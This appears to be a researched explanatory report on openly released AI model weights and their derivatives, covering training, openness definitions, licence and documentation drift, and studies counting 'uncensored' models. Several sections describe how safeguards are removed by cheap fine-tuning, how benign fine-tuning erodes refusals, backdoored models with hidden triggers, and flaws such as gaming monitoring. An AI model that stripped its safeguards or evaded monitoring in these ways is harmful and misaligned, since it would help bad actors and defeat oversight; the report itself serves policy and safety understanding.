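# Risks of openly released base AI models and the models built from them

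## What are open base models and their derivatives?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, are available for anyone to download. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and publish the result. A model made from another model's weights is called a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, at more than two million.

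People can use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, only through an app or a programming interface (API). Their developers can log requests, block accounts or replace the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do these things to copies that other people hold, and most of the safety concern comes from this lack of control. Developers usually train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but someone who has the weights can remove these refusals with further training.

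### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice another word for weights), which take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Software sets the weights during training by adjusting them slightly each time the model makes a mistake.

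Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and a language model usually learns to predict the next fragment of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by some thirty governments, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions in the same style, since both are plausible continuations.

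Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then reward better outputs and penalise worse ones (reinforcement learning). This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for things like instructions for making explosives. Safety training adjusts the same weights as all the other training, so a model file contains no separate safety component that its developer could lock. Products such as ChatGPT also have safeguards outside the model, including filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. These are ordinary software, and people who download the weights don't have to run them.

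Fine-tuning generally means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in its 2024 report on open weights that fine-tuning takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training from scratch. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This doesn't require access to the other model's weights, so it also works on closed models.

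### Two meanings of "base model"

People who train models from scratch use "base model" for a model that has only been through pretraining, while people who modify models use it for whatever model they started from. On Hugging Face, the uploader of a derivative can name its parent in a field called "base_model". The example value in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation is Zephyr 7B Beta, a chat model that a Hugging Face team fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. A base model in this wider sense may be several steps down a lineage, a chain of models each derived from the one before, and readers cannot tell from the term alone whether any of its ancestors had safety training.

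The difference matters because developers often release both a pretrained-only version and one with safety training. Someone who wants an unrestricted model would have to remove the refusals from the safety-trained version. The pretrained version has no refusal training, so they only have to teach it to follow instructions or write a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer they want. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a request about explosives, which the instruction-tuned model refuses but the pretrained model might not.

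Pretrained models refuse some requests. In *MLLMEraser* (2025), the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B declined sensitive requests without any specialised safety training. Developers can also build safety into pretraining itself. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested two variants of a method that adds safety reflections during pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the share of successful attacks on one benchmark fell from 9.89% to 2.92% with one variant and 1.01% with the other. But that benchmark used only prompts as attacks, and someone who has the weights can attack the model in other ways.

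### Degrees of openness

Publishing weights is not the same as making a model open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in 2024. Under this definition everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release three things:

- the weights and other parameters;
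- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Releasing only a model's weights is not enough to meet this definition. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Google's T5 were among those that passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, because components were missing or the legal terms were too restrictive. Most models called "open source" fall short in the same way. Marketing restricted releases as open source is known as "openwashing", which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists among the causes of confusion in the field.

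Fully open models also account for a shrinking share of downloads. In 2022, 79.3% of the Hugging Face downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined were of models with disclosed and available training data. By 2025 that share had fallen to about 39%, and models with undisclosed data had more downloads for the first time.

Some critics find even the official definition too lax. The security writer Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replied that practitioners do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model, and that requiring all the data would shut out fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) recorded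 that the point was still contested. The reply also raises a safety concern, because withholding data stops outsiders from auditing or rebuilding a model but does little to stop anyone from retraining it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) accordingly treats access to the weights as the component that matters most for governance.

In May 2026, the G7's digital ministers adopted four labels meant to replace the word "open" on its own (G7, 2026). All four cover models whose weights, and the code needed to run them, are free of charge.

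| Label | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Released | Released in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Released | Released, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; a detailed description then takes its place | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, region or commercial scale |

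The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the text, acknowledged that the second label is stricter about data than the 2024 definition.

The last two rows differ only in the licence. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build OLMo, sorts current licences into permissive ones, such as the MIT licence on DeepSeek's models and the Apache 2.0 licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and custom ones with added conditions. Llama's licence comes with an acceptable-use policy. Moonshot AI requires any company that sells access to models as a service and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 or its derivatives commercially.

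Such terms deter people who worry about lawsuits but are a weak barrier against anyone else. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Lambert points out that courts have yet to test many of these conditions.

### From training run to application

Suppose a company trains Heron, a language model with 30 billion weights. Until Heron is published, the company, as the original developer, controls the training text, the safety training, the tests, and whether to publish at all. It then uploads Heron Base, which has only been through pretraining, and Heron Chat, which has had safety training, to Hugging Face under a licence that forbids harmful use.

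From that day, the company controls only its own copy. It can release a better version, add filters to its own Heron service, and ask the platform to take the page down. It cannot see who is running Heron elsewhere or what they are using it for. The platform can delete the page or make users accept conditions before they download, but it cannot control files that people have already downloaded.

A group that writes medical software downloads Heron Chat and fine-tunes it on clinical notes. In legal texts this group is a "downstream developer" or "downstream modifier", shortened here to "modifier". To save money, the group trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that works alongside Heron's unchanged ones. It could also have merged Heron with another model by combining their weights, which takes no new data. The modifier chooses the training data and decides whether to repeat the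 safety tests. It also writes the model card, a page that describes the new model and lists its parent and licence.

Uploaders fill in these cards themselves, so the record has gaps. Longpre and colleagues had to hire annotators to trace derivations that were often missing from the platform's data. In their sample, 31.2% of downloads in 2025 went to models with no documented licence.

Next, a volunteer merges the adapter into Heron's weights and compresses the result by quantization, which means storing each weight with less precision, usually with some loss of quality. At 16 bits per weight, 30 billion weights take up 60 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped home computer. The volunteer trains nothing and is a redistributor, someone who repackages and republishes a model. A redistributor can decline to process a dangerous model, which matters because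 many users never visit the original developer's page. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three organisations that specialise in repackaging accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

Finally, a start-up builds a note-taking app for clinics on the compressed file. The start-up writes the model's standing instructions, adds filters, decides who gets an account and can switch to another model if this one causes problems. It may know very little about how the company trained Heron two steps earlier. If someone downloads the same file and runs it at home, nobody fills the start-up's role, so there is no log, and no filter unless the user installs one.

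Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, too large for almost anyone to run at home, so most people will use it through hosting companies. Willison counted seven offering it on the day Moonshot released the weights. A hosting company can monitor requests and refuse them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that the risk of malicious modification of frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill.

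### Why a release cannot be reversed

A downloaded copy of Heron runs without contacting the company and never expires. If the company deletes its page, people who have copies can still use them and upload them elsewhere. The French company Mistral could not even take down the original download of Mixtral 8x7B, because it released the model through BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another and no single party can stop the distribution. The NTIA uses this case to explain why developers cannot rescind access. Derivatives make withdrawal even harder. The compressed medical version of Heron is a full model, so it would still work if every copy of the original disappeared. An adapter distributed on its own would not, because it needs the original model to run.

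For the same reason, a developer who finds a flaw in an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, whereas a company can fix a closed model for every user at once. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removing a model from the big platforms as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to motivated ones. Most users also move on to better models over time, but someone planning harm needs only one copy that is good enough. Arguments over a particular release therefore tend to focus on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

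### Benefits

The same loss of control also has benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself and look for biases and security flaws, which makes problems more likely to be found but does not guarantee it. Some safety research, in particular work on what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, requires direct access to the weights. Hospitals and banks can keep confidential data on their own machines by running the model there, and it works without an internet connection. Communities can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one, and security teams can build defensive tools without depending on a few suppliers. Open weights also let small firms compete with the handful of companies that can afford frontier training runs. Many supporters care most about this because they do not want so few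 organisations to control the technology. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is about managing the risks, consider these benefits substantial and add that they grow when the developer also releases data and code.

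## What does a derivative inherit from its base model?

A modifier who fine-tunes a model starts with an exact copy of its weights and adjusts them. Everything the base model acquired in training, including its skills, knowledge, flaws and refusals, is therefore in the derivative too until further training changes it. The licence and model card are separate documents, so they accompany the derivative only if the modifier includes them. The derivative does not inherit filters that the original developer runs on its own servers.

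| Trait | Does it pass down? | How reliably? | What does it cost to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and knowledge | Yes, in the weights | Very, though narrow training can wear away unrelated skills | Little to specialise an existing skill, a lot to add a new kind |
| Flaws | Yes, in the weights | Probably very, but measurements are scarce | Depends on whether the modifier knows about the flaw |
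| Safeguards | Trained refusals do, external filters do not | Poorly, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals | Little |
| Licence terms | In law, usually | Unevenly, since many modifiers replace them | Nothing, beyond editing a label |
| Documentation | Only if the modifier copies or rewrites it | Poorly | Nothing to drop it, some work to redo it |

### How alike are relatives?

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It links parent models to their children using the platform's own records, which distinguish fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges. The tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's original has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, and only two of the fine-tunes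 have children of their own. Some other lineages on the platform run to nearly forty generations.

The researchers then measured how alike related models are, using only the fine-tuning links. They compared each model's metadata, a short record of details such as licence, language and task. They counted the terms in each record and gave more weight to rare ones. Two records score 1 if they contain the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Pairs from the same family scored much higher than random pairs, and close relatives generally scored higher than distant ones.

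Siblings (models derived from the same parent), however, were more alike than parent and child. This implies that the people who modify models tend to make the same changes, because random changes would leave siblings less like each other than like their parent. Common changes include a looser licence, fewer listed languages and a shorter model card.

These scores compare labels, which are only loosely connected to behaviour. Two siblings with identical metadata could differ in whether they still refuse dangerous requests. The trees also leave out every derivative whose uploader did not name a parent.

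### Capabilities and knowledge

A derivative inherits its base model's capabilities more reliably than any other trait, and those capabilities are the main reason people build on existing models. For example, the group that fine-tuned Heron on clinical notes did not have to train it on English first.

A better base model also tends to produce a better derivative. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a test on copies of a Qwen coding model. Cursor gave the copies three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies that were better at predicting code before the reinforcement learning reached higher rewards after it.

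Further training can also erode a model's skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In data from Laufer and colleagues, uploaders list many languages for large base models but usually only one or a few for their derivatives, most often English. Some derivatives may still handle the unlisted languages, since uploaders list the languages a model is meant for and rarely test the others.

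Adding a new kind of ability is much rarer. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, studied how the ability to handle images spreads, using a July 2025 snapshot of the same Hugging Face dataset with 3.02 million recorded links between models. Of 22,928 fine-tunes made from text-generation models, only 50 (0.218%) had a vision-language tag. When the parent had that tag, 65.9% of the fine-tunes kept it. Of all vision-language fine-tunes, 94.5% had a vision-language parent and 4.7% had a text-generation parent.

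Cebrian borrows the term "founder effect" from biology, where a population that descends from a few individuals carries their peculiarities. In a model family, the founder is a model that can process images, and this ability then spreads among its descendants. About 60% of the vision-language models had no recorded parent. Three founders account for 48.9% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and one of them, Donut, from the South Korean company Naver, accounts for 28.2%. Google's Gemma family got its first founder about a month after its first text model, while Z.AI's GLM family took about 26 months.

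Some tags are wrong. Quantization cannot add vision to a text model, yet 14 of 10,487 quantized copies of text-generation models carry a vision-language tag. In each case either the copy or its parent must be mislabelled, and some of the 50 fine-tunes may be mislabelled too. Missing parent records also inflate the number of apparent founders. Still, the gap between 0.2% and 65.9% is far too wide for mislabelling to explain.

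A modifier with enough money can greatly improve an ability the base model already has. Cursor built Composer 2, a coding model, from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineering work, the base model scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test. The score rose from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's setup, but Moonshot's own figure for the base model was already 73.0. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson put the base model's share of the total training compute at about a quarter. That would mean Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as had gone into Kimi K2.5. When a modifier does this much further training, the original developer's capability tests can no longer show what the derivative can do.

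Dangerous knowledge passes down along with useful knowledge, which is why some developers filter their training data before pretraining.

### Flaws

A derivative inherits flaws as well as skills through its base model's weights. Tse and colleagues list embedded biases, vulnerabilities to attack and an ability to game monitoring after deployment among these flaws. They warn that when a large share of applications is built on a few base models, one flaw can make many of those applications fail together.

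Fine-tuning might remove a flaw by accident, but a modifier who doesn't know about the flaw has no reason to train against it. Hidden behaviour is the hardest kind of flaw to detect. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, so a modifier whose tests never include the trigger will see nothing wrong.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, warns that a company can adapt and rename a downloaded Chinese model and pass it into other products, each of which carries the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin. The same would be true of an American or French model. This general claim fits how fine-tuning works, but it can't be used to estimate how often a particular flaw survives a particular amount of retraining.

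Derivatives can also acquire flaws that their base never had. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on a narrow task caused misaligned behaviour well beyond that task, and Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that behavioural traits can pass into a model through training data that seems unrelated to them. A derivative trained on another model's outputs may therefore pick up some of that model's traits, and a family tree that records only shared weights would not show this.

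Repairs spread less easily than flaws, because a flaw passes to derivatives without anyone deciding to pass it on, while a fix takes a decision and some work at every step. Suppose the company behind Heron discovers a phrase that makes Heron Chat ignore its instructions, and publishes a corrected version. The medical group has to notice the new version, fine-tune it on the clinical notes and test the result. Then the volunteer has to compress the new medical model, and the start-up has to replace the file in its app. If the medical group does nothing, the volunteer and the start-up have no corrected medical model to adopt.

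The delivery company DoorDash told US House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### Safeguards

Trained refusals pass down less reliably than grammar, although both are in the weights. Someone who fine-tunes a model on ordinary data for an ordinary purpose can end up with one that refuses less than its parent did. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this problem in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

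Later work supports and refines this finding. He and colleagues (2024) showed that some harmless examples do more damage than others, as *Safety Offset Learning* recounts. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* extends the finding to models that process sound. Tse and colleagues, writing for developers, note that commonly used datasets can have this effect and that current infrastructure does not deal with it adequately. A careful modifier using an ordinary dataset can therefore still weaken a model's safety, although the size of the loss varies.

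Part of the explanation is that training on clinical notes adjusts Heron's weights only to predict clinical notes better. Nearly every note requires English, so the training maintains that skill. But almost none contains a dangerous request, so nothing in the training corrects the model if it becomes less likely to refuse one. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2025) reports that safety does not occupy a separate region of the weights, so the modifier can't preserve it simply by leaving one part of the model unchanged.

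A safety-trained model that declines to explain something usually still has the knowledge, so a small shift in its tendency to decline is enough to expose it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even as refusals decline. The model seems to keep the information it needs to refuse but lose some of the connection between that information and its answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also studies this fragility, and its title likewise suggests that the fault lies in how the model routes a request to a refusal.

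If that account is right, repair should be possible, and researchers have proposed many methods. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, presents a patch for fine-tuned open-weight models that requires no further training. But a patch helps only if the person who modified the model tests the new version, notices the loss and applies the patch. A hobbyist who is pleased with how well a fine-tune writes fiction may never run a safety test.

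Deliberately removing a model's safeguards costs far less than training the model. The House committees put the computing cost of removal at a few thousand dollars for the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. They cite the US standards institute NIST, which identified that model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. Someone with bad intentions can therefore produce a derivative that keeps the capabilities the original developer paid to build but lacks the safeguards.

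### Licence terms

A modifier generally cannot give others more rights than the parent's licence granted. In practice, many change the label anyway. Laufer and colleagues found 320,065 parent-child links with a licence recorded at both ends, and the two licences differed in 14.98% of them. The changes had a clear direction. The researchers put the twenty most common licences in an order from upstream to downstream, and 84% of all changes followed it. Restrictive licences such as those of Gemma and Llama tended to come early in the order, while permissive and copyleft ones tended to come later. (A copyleft licence requires people who distribute a modified version to keep it under the same terms.)

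The low overall rate of licence change makes inheritance look stronger than it is. More than 60% of the licences reported on Hugging Face are Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have few restrictions to relax, so a derivative that keeps one of them is not evidence that restrictions survive.

Whether a licence change breaches the parent's terms depends on the parent's licence and on what else the modifier includes. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement, which forbids uses such as generating pornography. Modifiers who replace it most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, and neither contains such provisions. Someone who relabels a Gemma derivative this way and leaves out the agreement appears to be in breach, though Laufer and colleagues say only that such changes might violate the upstream terms. They compared labels, so they would count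 a modifier who changed the label but still attached Google's agreement as a case of drift.

Restrictions are lost even more often when a model becomes part of an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from Hugging Face into more than 136,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, a permissive licence replaced a more restrictive one. Licences written specifically for AI models, which often forbid certain uses, were kept in just 0.4% of cases.

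The study treats these steps as violations, which is probably too strict for some of them. A developer can put a permissive licence on their own code while still respecting the model's terms, and many projects contain only a line of code that downloads the model, without redistributing the weights. The study's prototype tool could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so most of these developers could have complied just by choosing a different licence.

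Even permissive licences have conditions, mainly that anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models labelled as permissively licensed included them. They found that 95.8% lacked the licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications that used a model with both, only 5.75% kept the notice. But 74.2% of applications fully complied in their own licensing, so the problem has more to do with habits on Hugging Face than with developers not understanding licences.

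The ban on harmful use is the important loss for safety, because a user who downloads a relabelled derivative may never learn the ban exists.

### Documentation

Almost every model in a family tree has some kind of model card, but the cards get shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which fine-tuning software inserts when it writes the card for the person modifying the model.

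A short model card can be enough when a redistributor has only compressed a model and links to the original page. For a fine-tuned model, even a complete copy of the parent's card could mislead, because the safety tests it describes were run on the parent, whose refusals may have been stronger. Documentation is the only one of the five traits that a modifier has to produce afresh, and the family trees suggest that many modifiers let software generate it.

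### Closed products on open bases

A derivative of an open model need not be open itself. A copyleft licence on the base model could require anyone who modifies it to share the versions they distribute, but few models have one. In a 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, 0.6% of the model licences were copyleft and 62.8% were permissive. Under a permissive licence, a company may download a model, improve it and keep the result private.

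Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. eWeek reported that users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model with the discovery. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and its technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Customers use the Composer models through Cursor's own product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the next version, Composer 2.5, which Cursor built from the same open weights, and lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

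Moonshot backed Cursor's account, saying that Cursor had used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot's standard terms would not have required Cursor to publish its model's weights either, judging by the licence for the earlier Kimi K2. That licence, which Willison quotes, adds one condition to the MIT licence: products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The condition also applies to products that use derivatives of the model.

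Because Cursor keeps Composer 2 closed, it has the control over the model that Moonshot gave up by releasing Kimi K2.5 openly, but outsiders cannot inspect Composer 2's weights. Until Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, its customers also had no reliable way to know which base model's flaws Composer 2 might have inherited.

A company can build on an open model without dealing with its developer. IANS reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where Chinese models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb told the House committees that it has no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and has paid none of them.

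Developers can adopt a base model more easily than they can replace it. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, told the same committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Anysphere cannot remove Kimi's contribution from Composer's weights, so it would have to start from a different base and repeat its own training.

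## How common are derivatives without safeguards, and can they be withdrawn?

Some modifiers deliberately remove a model's refusals and publish the result, usually labeled "uncensored". Hugging Face hosts thousands of these derivatives. They are well under 1% of the models on the platform, but anyone can find them with an ordinary search. People can download such software from Hugging Face and from GitHub, the main site for sharing code (WYSU, 2026), although Representative Andy Ogles said it was available on "kind of the black market" after House lawmakers attended a demonstration in April 2026. Deleting one of these models often doesn't make it unavailable, because other accounts republish it in compressed form.

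### Three counts

The most recent count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which the AI security company published in September. It covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is a page that holds a model's files). They then had an AI classifier, OpenAI's GPT-5, sort the candidates, and it rejected 30.3% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 consisted of:

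- 3,471 original models from which someone had removed the safeguards;
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models;
- 547 merges;
- 178 datasets for training models to comply with harmful requests.

The classifier made a single pass and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. The totals may overstate the number of distinct models, because they count repositories and several repositories can hold the same weights in different formats. But the search relied on uploaders' descriptions, so it would miss models that lost their refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning. Their uploaders would have no reason to call them uncensored.

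Two earlier studies used other methods. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, collected language models whose names, tags or model cards contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "roleplay". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, mapped how models and training datasets descend from one another, then trained a classifier to infer from a model's relatives whether it had safeguards. This method can find uncensored models even when their names don't identify them as such. They tested 84 of the models the classifier had flagged, and all 84 were uncensored.

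| Study | Data up to | Repositories | What it counts | Share that are compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Models with safeguards deliberately removed, plus merges and datasets | 66% |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Language models with telltale words in their labels | 47.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, whether or not they ever had any | 74.5% |

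The totals are similar partly by coincidence, because the definitions differ. The most important difference is that Lin and colleagues include Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained-only model that its developer released without safeguards, and several early EleutherAI models. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, and seven models released by Mistral and EleutherAI themselves account for roughly 40% of that. People who want a model that rarely refuses can therefore often use an original developer's upload instead of a version someone else has modified.

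Sokhansanj recorded a much lower total of 43.1 million downloads, although about a tenth of the repositories had no figures. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million alone. Neither figure shows how many people used the models, because one person may download the same model to a new cloud machine every morning, while another may download it once and use it on a laptop for years.

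Supply has grown quickly since then. Sokhansanj saw growth slowing in 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new base models. In November, however, a new tool largely automated the removal of safeguards. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

### What these models will answer

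A model labeled "uncensored" may still refuse harmful requests, so two of the studies tested some of these models. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts, on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier version of the study.) Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

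Strong safety training in the base model did not carry over to derivatives either. The unmodified Qwen models refused even more often than the unmodified Llama model, yet some of the most compliant derivatives were built on Qwen.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with 55 harmful prompts. Models without safeguards answered 69.29% of them without refusing, compared with 23.12% for models with safeguards. Compressed copies answered 68.11%, compared with 71.90% for the models they came from, so a redistributor's copy is nearly as unrestricted as the original.

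Both studies mainly measured whether models were willing to answer harmful requests. Lin and colleagues also had AI graders score how harmful the answers were, but a harmful answer may still be wrong, or no better than what a search engine returns. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open models. The results show that removing safeguards works, but not how much marginal risk the resulting models add.

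### Why deleting an upload leaves the model available

Most accounts that remove safeguards from models don't also redistribute compressed copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that removed safeguards and at least 1,011 that published compressed copies, and only 24% of the first group did both. Most of the accounts that removed safeguards (61%) published only one uncensored model. Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of the 8,164 copies, and the largest of them published 2,905.

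The largest account takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated process. The third-largest has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of them uncensored. An account like this seems to copy uncensored models because it copies nearly everything.

Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average. Suppose a modifier removes the refusals from Heron Chat and uploads the result, and two redistributors upload compressed copies of it. If Hugging Face deletes the modifier's page, the two copies stay up under the redistributors' accounts and still work.

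The number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4 per original, though. One prolific modifier's 192 models have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's average fewer than two. The average also doesn't show how many originals have no copies. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability. That is convincing for popular models, but an obscure model may well become unavailable if its only upload is removed.

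Deleting redistributors' accounts would remove more copies at once, so these accounts are an obvious target for any duty placed on hosting platforms. The one partial test so far came when the second-largest account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs states that copies of the account's models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Other accounts can also take over the work. Sokhansanj describes a redistributor who had made many of the most popular compressed models and was less active by 2025, while the total number of uncensored models kept rising.

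Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues looked for the 11,598 models in their study on five other platforms and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope, where the model cards named Hugging Face as the source. On Hugging Face, moderators depended on user reports, and only 16.5% of the models carried the platform's warning that they were not for all audiences.

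*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month.

All of these counts cover public pages. Nobody knows how many copies people keep on their own disks or pass around in private groups.

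### One lineage, from Mistral to Venice

Mistral-Small-24B is an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of it without refusals from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models. FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* reproduces the makers' description, which says that they aimed for the most uncensored version of the model and that Venice made it the default for all its users. As a business reason, the makers say that companies building on closed models depend on a supplier who can change the model's standing instructions or retire a version without warning, which often breaks the companies' software. Venice reports a 2.2% refusal rate for the finished model.

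Dolphin published the weights on Hugging Face as a 47.2-gigabyte download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Others then made and shared 73 copies. 10a Labs also found 77 GitHub repositories that use the model or Venice's paid service. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

Venice's service offers 144 models, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the 77 repositories may never use the Mistral derivative. Some of the 73 copies came from the account that has since disappeared.

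Mistral, Venice and Dolphin have very little control over copies of the model. Dolphin can take down its own upload and Venice can close a customer's account, but an app built on a redistributor's copy does not depend on any of them.

### Do modifiers choose by popularity or by origin?

In 10a Labs' data, 57% of the repositories descend from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones. Llama accounts for about half of the Western group and Qwen for 80% of the Chinese group. Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of all the repositories, and Google's Gemma and the Mistral models for around 10% each.

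The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Lin and colleagues' data, which go back to 2022, reflect an older mix of base models. Among the models whose files identified an architecture, 53% used Llama's, 22% used Mistral's and 10% used Qwen2's.

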